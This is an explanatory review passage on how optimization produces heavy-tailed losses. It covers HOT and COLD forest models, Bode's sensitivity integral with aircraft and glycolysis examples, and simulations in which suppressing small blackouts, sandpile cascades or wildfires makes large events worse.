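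| Cutting a document into files | 1 | About 1,000 times as large |
| Dividing a forest by firebreaks | 2 | About 10,000 times as large |

Optimization under a limited budget is therefore not enough to produce a heavy tail. The code also shows that a tuned design can be sensitive to changed risks without having a heavy tail. If all four symbols became equally common, the code would average 2.25 bits, which is worse than the equal-length code it replaced. The loss is modest because the longest code word has only three bits.

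### When an optimized system has a heavy tail

In the PLR model, a heavy tail requires four conditions:

- Some events are far less likely than others. If all kinds are equally likely, each gets the same protection and causes the same loss.
- Losses grow as a power of the shortage of protection. With a logarithm, as in data compression, the tail is exponential.
- Protection is scarce. If it is plentiful, the largest loss is small and the distribution stops abruptly.
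- The designer minimizes the average loss and has no special aversion to large ones.

The range of probabilities also limits the length of the tail. When protection is scarce, the ratio of the largest loss to the smallest is about the ratio of the largest probability to the smallest, raised to the power $b/(1+b)$. In a forest, fire sizes span three orders of magnitude only if spark probabilities span four and a half orders.

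In the three-event example, a designer with a budget of 2.5 instead of 1 can protect fully against the common and occasional events and has 0.5 left for the rare one. The loss from the rare event falls from 12 to 1, and the other two events cause no loss. If the designer can instead buy any amount of protection at a fixed price, it is worth buying full protection against every event whose probability exceeds the unit price divided by $c$. In the example, all losses disappear if the price is below 1/81.

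The exact form of the risks matters less. Marković and Gros note that in one dimension, exponential, Gaussian and power-law risks all lead to heavy tails. *Re-inventing Willis*, which traces how scientists repeatedly rediscovered the same explanations of power laws, objects that Carlson and Doyle assumed three power laws to obtain one: the cost of a failure as a function of its size, the cost of limiting failures to that size, and the number of sites with a given probability of failure.

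The lattice simulations satisfy the third assumption, although this is hard to see because their sparks have a Gaussian distribution, which does not look like a power law. In two dimensions, the area where the spark density lies between some value and twice that value is the same for every value below half the peak. The number of sites with failure probability $p$ is therefore proportional to $1/p$, which is a power law.

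*Re-inventing Willis* then partly withdraws the objection. The tail is still a power law if the number of sites follows any distribution that does not vanish at zero probability, so two assumptions are enough. For a forest, these two follow from the geometry of areas and perimeters, so they are hardly arbitrary. The exponent does depend on the distribution of sites, though. A two-dimensional forest has a cumulative exponent of 1.5 if the number of sites is proportional to $1/p$, but 3 if it levels off as $p$ approaches zero. In the second case, a fire ten times as large is a thousand times rarer, so very large fires are much less of a concern. For systems without such a geometry, researchers have to establish the first two power laws by measurement before the theory can explain a heavy tail.

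### Two competing exponents

Newman, Girvan and Farmer (2002), in *Optimal design, robustness, and risk aversion*, solved a different version of the forest and obtained a different exponent. They treated the forest as a continuous area and let the patch size $s$ vary smoothly from place to place. If $p(x)$ is the density of sparks at position $x$ and $k$ stands for the price of firebreaks, the yield in $d$ dimensions is

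$$Y = 1 - \int p(x)\,s(x)\,dx - k\,d\int s(x)^{-1/d}\,dx.$$

The first integral is the expected fire and the second is the cost of the firebreaks, which rises as patches get smaller. The best patch size is

$$s(x) = \left(\frac{k}{p(x)}\right)^{d/(d+1)}.$$

In two dimensions, patch size is thus proportional to $p^{-2/3}$, as in the PLR model with $b = 2$. The two models give the same way to protect the forest but different frequencies of large fires, because they count rare places differently.

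For Gaussian sparks in two dimensions, a spark has a one-in-a-thousand chance of landing where the spark density is less than a thousandth of its peak. Patches at the boundary of that region are $1{,}000^{2/3} = 100$ times as large as those at the peak. One fire in a thousand is therefore at least 100 times the smallest size, which corresponds to a cumulative exponent of 3/2. In $d$ dimensions, the exponent is $1 + 1/d$ instead of $1/d$.

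Newman and colleagues confirmed the formula in simulations of a line of 10,000 sites and a 128 by 128 lattice. Carlson and Doyle had found an exponent of about 1 in two dimensions, and Newman and colleagues suggested that Carlson and Doyle's simulations may have had too few data points.

The difference has large consequences. The following comparison assumes a forest whose fire sizes span four orders of magnitude.

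| | Exponent 1/2 (PLR) | Exponent 3/2 (continuous forest) |
|---|---|---|
| A fire 100 times as large is | 10 times rarer | 1,000 times rarer |
| Share of burned area due to fires at least a tenth of the maximum size | 69% | 2% |

With the smaller exponent, a few great fires do most of the damage. With the larger one, small fires do most of it.

Manning and colleagues traced the disagreement to the amount of protection. Their "cuts model" is a one-dimensional forest in which a designer places a fixed number of infinitely thin cuts, with sparks that become exponentially rarer along the line. To get a solvable equation, they replaced the expected loss with a related cost and proved that the two give the same result for very small and very large events. If one measures length in units of the distance over which the spark density falls by a factor of $e$ (about 2.72), each segment determines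 the next:

$$l_{i+1} = e^{\,l_i} - 1.$$

Where cuts are close together, neighboring segments have nearly the same length. For example, a segment of length 0.01 precedes one of length 0.01005. Patch size therefore changes almost smoothly, as Newman and colleagues assumed. In this dense regime the cumulative exponent is 2, which is $1 + 1/d$ for $d = 1$. Where cuts are far apart, the lengths grow rapidly. A segment of length 1 leads to segments of length 1.7, 4.6 and 96, and then to one whose length has 42 digits. In this sparse regime the exponent approaches 1, which is $1/d$.

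A single forest has very few segments in the sparse regime, so its tail has only a few widely spaced points. Manning and colleagues filled in the tail by combining many forests with slightly different starting cuts, and the exponent stayed close to 1.

In the PLR model, too, the exponent $1/d$ depends on an added assumption, that the losses are densely spaced, for instance because the data are a mixture from many systems. If $b$ is 1 and each kind of event is instead four times less likely than the one before, each loss is about twice the previous one, and the chance of a loss of at least $l$ falls as $1/l^2$ rather than $1/l$. Manning and colleagues found the same exponent of 2 when they ran the PLR model with ten categories of exponentially decreasing probability.

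They argue that most real data sets are such mixtures. They also argue that few people monitor small fires, outages or file downloads, so records mainly cover large events, for which protection is sparse. This would explain why they knew of no clear data that matched the exponent $1 + 1/d$.

The reconciliation is convincing in one dimension. In two dimensions, the cuts model works only with extra restrictions, such as a rectangular grid, and Manning and colleagues left a full treatment of mixtures to later work. The exponent of 1/2 for forests therefore depends partly on an analogy. The theory also allows a range of exponents, so a measured exponent is a weak test of it. In the cuts model, small events have an exponent of 2 when the spark density falls exponentially with distance, but only 4/3 when it falls as the inverse cube of distance.

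### Risk aversion

In all these models, the best design is the one with the lowest average loss. Newman and colleagues object that this goal is unwise even for a designer who knows the risks perfectly and builds without errors, because the resulting tail of losses includes ruinous fires.

They compare it to a gambler who maximizes expected winnings. Suppose a bet triples the stake with probability one half and otherwise loses it. After ten bets, a gambler who stakes everything each time has an expected wealth of about 58 times the starting sum, but only a 1 in 1,024 chance of having any money left. A more cautious gambler gives up some expected winnings and avoids ruin.

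To model such caution, Newman and colleagues borrowed a utility function from economics, a formula for how good an outcome is for the person who makes the choice. If a fire burns a share $s$ of the forest, the utility is

$$u(s) = \frac{(1-s)^a}{a}.$$

With $a = 1$, maximizing expected utility is the same as minimizing the average loss, which gives the ordinary HOT design. When $a$ is below 1, the designer is risk-averse. When $a$ is negative, the utility of losing the whole forest is minus infinity. A risk-neutral designer considers one loss of 90% as bad as nine losses of 10%, while a designer with $a = -3$ considers it about as bad as 2,700 of them.

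Newman and colleagues call the resulting designs "constrained optimization with limited deviations", or COLD. The best patch size now satisfies

$$p(x)\,s(x)^{(d+1)/d}\,\left[1-s(x)\right]^{a-1} = \lambda,$$

where $\lambda$ is again the same everywhere. For small patches the factor in square brackets is close to 1 and the HOT rule applies. It matters when patches become a sizable part of the forest. Suppose that in two dimensions a HOT and a COLD design both have patches of 0.1% of the forest where sparks are most common. Where sparks are 10,000 times rarer, the HOT patch covers 46% of the forest, and the COLD patch with $a = -3$ only about 23%. The power law survives for small fires, but the largest fires become much rarer.

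On a 128 by 128 lattice with Gaussian sparks, this caution was cheap:

| Design | Average yield |
|---|---|
| HOT ($a = 1$) | 0.904 |
| COLD ($a = -3$) | 0.900 |
| COLD ($a = -5$) | 0.888 |

The strongest aversion to risk reduced the yield by less than 2%, but it increased the combined losses to fires and firebreaks by about a sixth, from 9.6% of the lattice in the HOT design to 11.2% in the most cautious one. Newman and colleagues add that the reduction in yield could be greater in other models, including the PLR model and forests with expensive firebreaks.

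They also conjecture that COLD designs are more robust to construction errors and changes in the sparks. They reason that the largest patches are smaller, so a gap in a firebreak joins smaller patches and a spark in an unexpected place burns less. They did not test this. The three-event example of the PLR model can provide a small check on both points. The table compares four ways to divide the same budget, before and after 8 percentage points of probability move from the common event to the rare one.

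| Protection for the common, occasional and rare events | Worst loss | Average loss, risks as expected | Average loss after the shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8/13, 4/13, 1/13 (tuned) | 12 | 1.09 | 2.00 |
| 0.58, 0.30, 0.12 | 7.3 | 1.12 | 1.65 |
| 0.50, 0.30, 0.20 | 4 | 1.30 | 1.54 |
| 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 (equal) | 2 | 2.00 | 2.00 |

The first step away from the tuned design lowers the worst loss by almost 40% and raises the average loss by only about 3%, because small changes near an optimum have little effect on the average. Further steps raise the average more, and equal division has an average loss 84% higher than that of the tuned design. Both cautious designs do better than the tuned design after the shift, as the conjecture implies. They would do worse than the tuned design if the common event became even more common, so the benefit depends on which way the designer's estimates are wrong.

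Manning and colleagues accept that the power law in event sizes depends on minimizing the average size. They write that a heavy penalty on large events moves resources toward preventing them, but leads to more small events and a larger average. But some kinds of risk aversion only make the tail steeper. If the harm from a fire grows as the square of its area, the best patch size in a forest is proportional to $p^{-2/5}$ instead of $p^{-2/3}$. Fire sizes still follow a power law, and if the sparks have a Gaussian distribution, the exponent rises from 1.5 to 2.5. Newman and colleagues get a sharp cutoff because their utility function makes the loss of the whole forest infinitely bad.

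Newman and colleagues show that the utilities of events in a COLD design still have a power-law tail. With $a = -3$, the cumulative exponent is 4/3. The cautious designer has made huge fires rare, but assigns them such large negative utilities that the distribution of utilities is still heavy-tailed.

Whether real systems are closer to HOT or to COLD depends on who or what does the optimizing. Newman and colleagues expect risk-averse people to prefer COLD designs. They suggest that natural selection may just maximize yield, though over long periods it might favor COLD designs because these survive rare events. In the evolving lattices, the tortoises outlasted the hares by surviving rare events, although they were not risk-averse.

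A COLD designer still relies on estimated probabilities. As the expected density of sparks in one place approaches zero, the patch there can grow toward the size of the whole forest, though more slowly than in a HOT design. If the estimate is wrong by many orders of magnitude, a single spark can still burn most of the forest.

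## Control theory and the limits on reducing sensitivity

In the HOT models, fragility comes from optimizing with limited resources for protection, and adding resources reduces it. Control theory has a stronger result for a narrower class of systems. Bode's integral, named after the engineer Hendrik Bode, limits how much any controller of a certain kind can reduce a system's response to disturbances, whether or not the system has been optimized.

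### Feedback and the sensitivity function

A feedback controller measures a system's output and uses it to correct the system. *An engineering viewpoint on biological robustness* (Khammash, 2016) describes an early electronic example. In the 1920s, telephone amplifiers used vacuum tubes whose gain (the factor by which they amplify a signal) drifted so much that someone had to adjust the amplifiers every hour. In 1927 Harold Black, an engineer at Bell Labs, fed part of the output back into the input with its sign reversed. If the amplifier alone has gain $A$ and a fraction $\beta$ of the output returns, the overall gain is $A/(1+A\beta)$. With $A = 100{,}000$ and $\beta = 0.01$, the overall gain is 99.9, and it falls only to 99.8 if $A$ drops by half.

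Black gave up most of the gain for this stability, and the circuit became sensitive to the resistors that set $\beta$. Khammash considers this a good trade because precise resistors are much easier to make than precise high-gain amplifiers.

Most disturbances vary over time. Engineers treat them as sums of sine waves with different frequencies $\omega$, measured in radians per second (one cycle is about 6.28 radians). The loop gain $L$ describes how a wave's size and timing change on one trip around the feedback loop, and the sensitivity function is

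$$S(\omega) = \frac{1}{1+L(\omega)}.$$

The magnitude of the sensitivity function, $|S|$, is the ratio of a disturbance's effect with feedback to its effect without feedback. Feedback halves the effect when $|S| = 0.5$ and doubles it when $|S| = 2$.

Feedback can amplify a disturbance because corrections take time. Suppose a wave returns from the loop at half its size and half a cycle late. The correction adds to the disturbance it should oppose, so $L$ is $-0.5$ and $S$ is 2. If the wave returns at full size and half a cycle late, $L$ is $-1$, $S$ is infinite, and the loop keeps oscillating by itself.

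### Bode's integral

Bode's integral adds up the logarithm of $|S|$ over all frequencies:

$$\int_0^\infty \ln|S(\omega)|\,d\omega = \pi\sum_i \mathrm{Re}(p_i).$$

The $p_i$ are the unstable poles of the system and its controller before the loop is closed. A real pole at $p$ makes a small deviation grow as $e^{pt}$. If there are no unstable poles, the integral is zero.

The formula requires a linear system whose properties do not change over time. In a linear system, doubling the disturbance doubles the response. The system must also be stable with feedback, and the loop gain must fall faster than $1/\omega$ at high frequencies. If the loop gain fell exactly as $1/\omega$, as in an ideal integrator, $|S|$ could be below 1 at every frequency, so feedback would not amplify any disturbance. Real sensors and motors add further lags, so the loop gain eventually falls faster.

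The curve of $\ln|S|$ is negative where feedback damps a disturbance and positive where it amplifies one, and in a stable system the negative and positive areas under it must cancel. Halving sensitivity over a band of 10 rad/s creates a negative area of $10 \ln 2 \approx 6.93$, which amplification at other frequencies must offset. The wider the band over which this amplification is spread, the smaller it needs to be.

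| Width of the amplified band | Amplification |
|---|---|
| 100 rad/s | 1.07 times |
| 10 rad/s | 2 times |
| 5 rad/s | 4 times |
| 2 rad/s | 32 times |

Designers can rarely spread the amplification so thinly that nobody notices it, though the first row suggests they could. Gunter Stein, a control engineer at Honeywell, explains why in *Respect the Unstable* (Stein, 2003). He calls the conserved quantity "dirt" and compares a control designer to a ditch digger, who can move dirt but never get rid of it. Spreading the amplification thinly requires the loop to respond very precisely over a huge range of frequencies. Physical hardware is predictable only up to some frequency, which Stein calls the available bandwidth. Above it, designers can count on little more than a rapidly falling loop gain, so nearly all the amplification has to fit below it.

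Unstable systems are harder to control because the amplified area must exceed the damped one. For example, a stick balanced upright on a hand, with all its mass at the top, has an unstable pole $p = \sqrt{g/\ell}$, where $g$ is the acceleration of gravity and $\ell$ is the stick's length, so a shorter stick falls faster. If $|S|$ is constant up to the available bandwidth $\Omega$ and 1 above it, the lowest possible value of that constant is $e^{\pi p/\Omega}$. Stein puts a person's available bandwidth at 10 to 15 rad/s. At 12.5 rad/s, the minimum is about 2.2 for a stick of one metre, 4.8 for 25 centimetres and 12 for 10 centimetres. With such high sensitivity, even slight errors in the person's movements make the stick fall.

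Stein used the same calculation to explain a problem with the X-29, an experimental airplane with forward-swept wings. In some flight conditions it had an unstable pole at 6 rad/s, so deviations doubled in about an eighth of a second. Fuselage bending and the computers' sampling rate limited the available bandwidth to about 40 rad/s, and the designers wanted good damping up to 3 rad/s. Stein found that any controller meeting these requirements would have to amplify disturbances at higher frequencies by a factor of about 1.75. With a stable airframe and the same hardware and damping, the factor would be about 1.08.

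Several design teams failed to meet the military standard for stability margins, and the X-29 flew only under a special exemption. Its safety margin was thin, as Bode's integral had implied, but the integral did not predict a crash, and the aircraft completed 374 test flights without incident.

Stein also describes a more abrupt kind of fragility, which arises when a control surface reaches its maximum speed. In a simulation of the X-29, small commands produced an ordinary response, but slightly larger ones made the airplane diverge. Investigators attributed the 1989 crash of a Saab Gripen prototype to oscillations that arose this way, and a redesigned version crashed in 1993 for similar reasons. The boundary between ordinary response and divergence exists because an unstable system is being stabilized with limited force or speed. Bode's integral does not describe this boundary, because a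 system whose actuators have hit their limits is no longer linear.

### Oscillations in glycolysis

Csete and Doyle (2002), in *Reverse Engineering of Biological Complexity*, extended the argument to living things. They define fragility as $\log|S|$ and describe Bode's integral as a law of "conservation of fragility". In their example, a controller accumulates past errors until it has cancelled any constant disturbance. The system's final output is correct even if the actuator's strength varies a hundredfold. A stronger actuator speeds up the response but also makes it oscillate and raises the peak of $|S|$. Csete and Doyle argue that such tradeoffs presumably constrain evolution as well as engineers.

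Chandra, Buzi and Doyle (2011) worked out a biological case in *Glycolytic Oscillations and Limits on Robust Efficiency*. In glycolysis, cells break down glucose to make ATP, which supplies most of their energy. The early steps consume ATP, and later steps produce more than the early ones used. Cells regulate glycolysis partly through phosphofructokinase (PFK), an early-step enzyme that ATP inhibits. When ATP runs low, PFK speeds up, which uses even more ATP before the later steps produce a gain.

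In the simplified model of Chandra and colleagues, $h$ is the strength of this inhibition and $k$ is the rate of the later steps, which depends on how much enzyme the cell makes. A second feedback of strength $g$ acts on pyruvate kinase, an enzyme in a later step. The first reaction uses $q$ units of ATP, and its rate increases with ATP according to an exponent $a$. A lasting change in demand then shifts the ATP level by $1/(h-a)$ times as much. Stronger inhibition makes this error smaller, but the system is stable only if

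$$0 < h-a < \frac{k+g(1+q)}{q}.$$

At the upper limit, ATP starts to oscillate. A cell therefore cannot reduce the error below $q/(k+g(1+q))$ without losing stability. Chandra and colleagues conclude that the oscillations need not have any function and may be a side effect of this tradeoff.

That limit assumes a constant feedback strength. They also derived one that holds for every linear controller, however complex, that uses the ATP level to regulate PFK. Under this second limit, the peak of $|S|$ is at least $(z+p)/|z-p|$, where $z = k/q$ and $p$ is the model's unstable pole. They then proved a weighted version of Bode's integral, under which a cell has to make up for damping mainly at frequencies below $z$. The table applies the first two limits to three hypothetical cells in which $a$ and $q$ are 1.

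| Cell | Smallest change in ATP after a 1% change in demand | Lowest possible peak of the sensitivity function |
|---|---|---|
| $k=3$, no second feedback | 0.33% | 1.55 |
| $k=3$, second feedback with $g=1$ | 0.20% | 1.37 |
| $k=6$, no second feedback | 0.17% | 1.30 |

Each change makes the cell more robust in both respects, but a higher $k$ requires more or better enzymes, and the second feedback requires a more complex enzyme.

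Chandra and colleagues looked for these effects under conditions that the theory predicted would make them especially severe. They grew yeast in ethanol, which lowered the levels of the enzymes for the later steps. They then starved the yeast briefly and switched it suddenly to glucose without oxygen. They tracked single cells through the natural fluorescence of NADH, a molecule involved in the process. Some of the ethanol-grown cells fluctuated before settling down, while cells grown in glucose did not fluctuate. No isolated cell oscillated indefinitely under any conditions they tried, although earlier researchers had seen lasting oscillations in cell extracts and dense suspensions.

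The experiment supports the prediction that low enzyme levels make the response less steady. It does not test the conservation law, because Chandra and colleagues did not measure $|S|$ across frequencies. They also acknowledge that their model has limited quantitative predictive power. Regulation can still work in a system that oscillates. In a separate model of yeast glycolysis, Gehrmann and colleagues (2011) found that the stationary ATP level remained constant when supply or demand changed, despite oscillations and random noise.

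### Is fragility conserved?

The best argument for Doyle's view is that Bode's integral assumes little about the controller. Neither a better algorithm nor natural selection can overcome this limit as long as the system is roughly linear near its normal state. Because hardware has finite bandwidth, the amplification can't be spread harmlessly over an unlimited range of frequencies. Chandra and colleagues add that most details they left out of their model make the tradeoffs worse. Feedback is also everywhere in cells and machines, so a limit on it applies to far more systems than a theorem about forests would.

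However, the conserved quantity is much narrower than "fragility" in the ordinary sense. It is the sum, over frequencies, of the logarithm of one output's sensitivity to disturbances. Total harm is not conserved. Suppose a controller halves sensitivity in one band of 10 rad/s and doubles it in another of the same width. The variance (mean squared size) of the response falls to a quarter in the first band and quadruples in the second. If 99% of the disturbance's variance is in the first band and 1% in the second, feedback reduces the total variance of the response by about 71%. Feedback lowers the total as long as the second band's share is below 20%.

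If the whole disturbance moves to the second band, the variance is four times what it would be without control. Feedback is riskier in this respect than the firebreaks in the lattice model, which never made a fire larger than it would have been without them.

The integral does not depend on how often disturbances occur, so the amplification falls on rare frequencies only if designers or natural selection have put it there. Khammash describes this placement as good design and cites an experiment in which other researchers exposed yeast to osmotic stress (a change in the concentration of dissolved substances around the cells) that rose and fell at different rates. The yeast coped with a steady increase, but its growth slowed severely when the stress oscillated at one particular frequency. The researchers regarded such oscillations as unnatural, so yeast would have been under little selection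 pressure to withstand them.

The theorem also does not support the heavy-tail claim. A linear system multiplies small and large waves of the same frequency by the same factor, and if the disturbances have a normal distribution, so does the response. The theorem does not imply the suppression claim either, because it describes a tradeoff between frequencies, not between small and large events. Csete and Doyle go well beyond the theorem when they list "rare but catastrophic cascading failures" among the signatures of complex regulation. One of their examples is a toy robot with a software bug that makes it seek collisions instead of avoiding them. A simpler toy would not have this fragility, but Bode's integral does not measure it.

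Chandra and colleagues say that researchers can extend such limits to nonlinear systems, using more complex definitions and proofs, but that many questions remain open. Claims about power grids with switching relays, or about AI models whose training trades one kind of failure for another, therefore need separate evidence. *Complexity and robustness* makes the broader claim that robustness and fragility are inevitably intertwined, but that claim is generalized from theory and examples and does not follow from this theorem.

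Evidence from biology is mixed for other kinds of robustness. *Fundamental Trade-Offs in the Robustness of Biological Systems with Feedback Regulation* reports a computational search for designs that are insensitive to two biochemical parameters at once. In a gene that represses itself, the search could reduce one sensitivity only by increasing the other. A gene that activates itself and a toggle switch (a circuit with two stable states) showed no such tradeoff.

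*Violations of robustness trade-offs* (Kitano, 2010) suggests that these tradeoffs may hold only in systems that are already well optimized, since a poor design can improve in several respects at once. The yeast measurements in *Performance and robustness analysis reveals phenotypic trade-offs in yeast* do not fit this idea well. Robustness fell as performance rose for ethanol and biomass yields, but the two rose together for growth rate, which natural selection has probably optimized more. However, these correlations cannot show the limits of the best possible design.

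Even where Bode's integral holds exactly, designers can loosen its practical limits. Faster sensors and actuators widen the available bandwidth, so the same area can be spread over more frequencies with less amplification at each. Changing the system itself can help more than improving the controller. Khammash compares cars with front-wheel steering to cars with rear-wheel steering. A car with rear-wheel steering first moves slightly in the wrong direction, which makes it hard to control at speed, and no controller can remove this effect.

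Khammash describes a similar problem in models of stem cells. If each daughter cell must either remain a stem cell or mature, a signal to make more stem cells at first reduces the supply of mature cells, which rises only after the additional stem cells begin producing them. When the model allows a third outcome, such as dying or becoming another type of cell, feedback can regulate stem cell renewal and maturation separately and damps disturbances much better.

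The standard integral applies to a controller that reacts to errors in the output. Chandra and colleagues note that organisms can greatly reduce such limits with advance information, either by using vision and hearing to detect disturbances before they arrive or by anticipating regular changes such as day and night. Spare capacity also helps, and Whitacre (2010), in *Degeneracy*, argues that it is more useful when parts have partly overlapping functions. A part with little to do can then take over work from an overloaded one, which frees others to help elsewhere. This hypothesis is supported by simple models, but it is about robustness in general and does not directly concern Bode's integral.

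Doyle's more recent work is largely about making better use of limited hardware. In a statement for *NeuroAI and Beyond* (Fellous, Cauwenberghs and colleagues, 2026), he recalls that the optimal control methods of the 1970s "failed miserably on robustness" and that robust control replaced them in most engineering applications. This history fits the idea in HOT that optimized designs are fragile, but it also shows that engineers could reduce much of the fragility by designing for robustness.

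In the statement, Doyle emphasizes layered architectures, in which fast, simple control loops work beneath slower, more flexible ones, as reflexes do beneath planning in the brain. He credits a newer method, System Level Synthesis, with making the lower layers robust even when signals arrive late and each part communicates with only a few others. He also argues that the brain needs its extensive internal feedback to overcome the delays and sparse connections of its neurons.

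## Simulations of suppressing small events

In the basic HOT models, nothing accumulates between events, so they cannot show whether suppressing small events makes later ones larger. In the evolving lattices, past sparks do affect later fires, since the hares lost barriers wherever no spark had landed for a while, but Zhou and colleagues did not simulate fire suppression.

Testing the suppression claim requires a model in which the system's state carries over from one event to the next. Researchers have built such models of power grids, sandpiles and forests.

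### Blackouts in a growing power grid

In 2003 Carreras, Lynch, Newman and Dobson tested ways to reduce blackouts in a simulation called OPA, in which the grid changes over the years. On each simulated day, demand fluctuates at random and the program sets how much each power station generates. A line may fail by accident, which shifts its power to other lines, and any that become overloaded may fail too. The program adjusts generation, cuts off some customers if necessary, and repeats the calculation until no more lines fail.

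Over the longer run, average demand grows by about 1.8% a year, and engineers add capacity to lines that were overloaded in a blackout. Together these processes keep the grid near its limits. While lines have plenty of spare capacity, blackouts and upgrades are rare, and growing demand uses up the spare capacity. Blackouts then become more common and prompt more upgrades.

One of the measures, which represents operators dealing promptly with minor problems, prevented overloaded lines from failing as long as only a few were overloaded. In a version the group published in 2007, which used a standard 118-node test network, overloaded lines could fail only if at least 30 were overloaded at once. Small blackouts became rarer, but once the grid had settled into its new long-run state, large blackouts were more frequent than before.

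The effect arises because load keeps rising. A line that carries 70% of its capacity reaches its limit after about 20 years of 1.8% annual growth unless someone strengthens it. Small blackouts had been prompting engineers to strengthen lines. Without those blackouts, more lines approach their limits at the same time, leaving less spare capacity throughout the grid when operators fail to contain a disturbance.

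Other measures did not have this effect, and some reduced blackouts of all sizes while leaving the ratio of large to small ones about the same. In related simulations by the same group, more reliable components could also make large blackouts more frequent, but some kinds of redundancy made large blackouts rarer and very small ones more common.

The harmful result depends on the rule that blackouts trigger upgrades. If planners added capacity whenever a line came close to its limit, preventing small blackouts would not delay upgrades. The simulations also compare long-run states. Just after operators adopt the measure, the grid has as much spare capacity as before and fails less often, so several years with fewer blackouts would not show that the measure is safe.

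### Steering a sandpile

*Controlling Self-Organizing Dynamics on Networks Using Models that Self-Organize* (Noël, Brummitt and D'Souza, 2013) cites the blackout result as one reason to study how control changes a self-organizing system. It uses a sandpile model on a random network of a million nodes, each with three neighbors. A node can hold two grains. A third makes it topple and send one grain to each neighbor, and each grain has a 5% chance of disappearing as it moves.

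The controller in this model can only influence where each new grain lands, and cannot change the network or stop a cascade. If she keeps grains away from full nodes, few of them start a cascade. Noël and colleagues compare this to extinguishing every forest fire. If she aims for full nodes, nearly every grain starts a cascade, which is like deliberately setting fires in fire-prone areas.

When only 5% of grains started a cascade, the distribution of cascade sizes had a heavier tail than without control. When 99% did, large cascades became rarer and small ones more common.

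A short calculation explains both results. Each toppling sends out three grains, and on average 0.15 of them leave the network. One grain arrives per step, so in the long run an average of one must leave per step, which takes $1/0.15 \approx 6.7$ topplings. The controller cannot change this average, so if she prevents most cascades, the remaining ones must be larger on average. The table applies the formulas of Noël and colleagues to three levels of control. In the last column, a value of 1 would mean that the network is critical.

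| Grains that start a cascade | Average topplings per cascade | Further topplings that each one sets off, after the first |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 133 | 0.99 |
| 50% | 13 | 0.89 |
| 99% | 6.7 | 0.79 |

Avoiding cascades pushes the network toward the critical state. On average, the network is fuller around the nodes that do topple, so each toppling is more likely to cause another.

If harm is proportional to the number of topplings, avoiding small cascades makes no difference to total harm in the long run. It matters when one huge cascade is worse than many small ones with the same total number of topplings. Noël and colleagues modeled this with costs that rise faster than cascade size, and they counted each step without a cascade as a benefit, since infrastructure usually earns money on quiet days. In one example, the cost per toppling was much higher for cascades beyond a size of 1,000, and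 the lowest-cost policy was to let about 38% of grains start a cascade. In another, the cost grew as the size to the power 1.3, and the optimal share of grains was about 24%. The optimal number of small cascades increased as large ones were penalized more heavily.

These optimal shares depend on invented costs, and the simplest version of the model ignores the effort of finding full nodes. The finding of a heavier tail is more reliable because it follows from the balance between sand entering and leaving the system. Noël and colleagues suggest that allowing more control between cascades would turn their model into a "dynamic version" of HOT, in which the designer has to deal with the aftermath of each event.

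### Fuel that small fires would have burned

Vegetation can play the same role as sand. Suppose it adds 100 tonnes of fuel a year to a region where only fire removes fuel, and small and large fires each burn 50 tonnes a year on average. If crews put out all the small fires, fuel accumulates until the large fires burn an average of 100 tonnes a year, by occurring more often, burning more fuel each time, or both.

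In *Fire suppression makes wildfires more severe and accentuates impacts of climate change*, Kreider, Higuera and colleagues (2024) call this delayed effect the "fire suppression paradox": putting out a fire today makes later fires harder to put out. The effect is weaker if dead wood decays, growth slows as the forest fills up, or people thin the forest or burn it deliberately in mild weather, because all of these limit fuel without a wildfire.

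In a forest model, less fire can also let separate patches of trees grow together. Białecki, Bagchi and Tutiya (2025) modeled this in *The Random Domino Automaton on the Bethe Lattice and Power-Law Cluster-Size Distributions*. Their forest grows on an infinite branching network without loops, where every site has three neighbors. A new tree can start a patch, enlarge one, or join two or three together, and a fire removes a whole patch. They solved the model for the case where every patch is equally likely to burn, whatever its size.

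Changing only the rate at which fires remove patches changed the distribution of patch sizes from nearly exponential to a power law. Beyond the rate that produces the power law, the model has no steady state. Białecki and colleagues found that three patches joining at once contributed greatly to the long tail, since this can turn moderate patches into a large one in a single step.

The equations leave out correlations between neighboring patches, and a network without loops represents a landscape only crudely. The model also changes the fire rate for all patches together, as the Drossel-Schwabl model does when lightning becomes rarer. Real crews are much better at stopping small, mild fires than large, intense ones, and this difference matters even where no extra fuel builds up.

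### Selecting which fires escape

Kreider and colleagues use the term "suppression bias" for the immediate effect of stopping some types of fire more often than others. Crews easily put out low-intensity fires, so the fires that escape tend to burn in extreme weather. Unlike the paradox, the bias doesn't depend on changes in the forest over time.

To isolate this effect, they simulated thousands of fires under identical weather, fuel and ignition conditions and varied only the suppression. One scenario had no suppression. In the others, firefighters made an initial attack on each fire and tried to contain any that escaped. Three scenarios had increasing levels of "regressive" suppression, which removes mild fires more than intense ones. Under "progressive" suppression, crews concentrated on the more intense fires, up to the intensity at which nobody can control them.

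Kreider and colleagues repeated the simulations with increasingly dry vegetation and, separately, with increasing amounts of fuel. Each range covered the equivalent of 240 years of change. The amount of fuel was an input to these simulations, so extinguishing a fire did not leave extra fuel for later ones.

The simulations measured severity on a scale from 0 (unburned) to 3. Maximum regressive suppression raised average severity by about 0.21 points, about the same increase as 102 years of projected drying would have caused without suppression. The share of each fire that burned at high severity more than doubled. The largest 1% of fires accounted for 91% of the burned area, compared with 4% without suppression.

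Regressive suppression still reduced the total burned area under the same climate and fuel conditions. Average severity can rise even as the damage falls. Suppose that in one season, ninety mild fires burn 10 hectares each, a tenth of it severely, and ten extreme fires burn 100 hectares each, half of it severely. If crews put out all the mild fires before they spread but none of the extreme ones, the share of burned land that burns severely rises from 31% to 50%, while the total burned area falls from 1,900 to 1,000 hectares and the severely burned area falls from 590 to 500.

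| | No suppression | Mild fires extinguished |
|---|---|---|
| Total burned area | 1,900 hectares | 1,000 hectares |
| Severely burned area | 590 hectares | 500 hectares |
| Share burned severely | 31% | 50% |

Average severity rises only because suppression removes the mild fires from the average. No extreme fire has become larger or more severe, and the forest is better off that season unless it needs the mild fires. It may well need them, since Kreider and colleagues point out that mild fires reduce fuel and that many species depend on fire.

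The simulated burned area also grew faster under suppression as conditions worsened. The table gives the time it took to double.

| Suppression | As the climate dries | As fuel accumulates |
|---|---|---|
| None | 39 years | 94 years |
| Maximum regressive | 14 years | 19 years |
| Progressive | 44 years | 133 years |

This faster growth starts from a lower level. Without crews, the area burned might rise from 1,000 hectares in mild conditions to 2,000 in harsh ones. If crews prevent 90% of the burning in mild conditions but only half of it in harsh ones, the burned area rises from 100 hectares to 1,000. It grows tenfold instead of twofold but remains smaller than it would be without crews. People who had adapted to the earlier level would nevertheless face a much more abrupt change.

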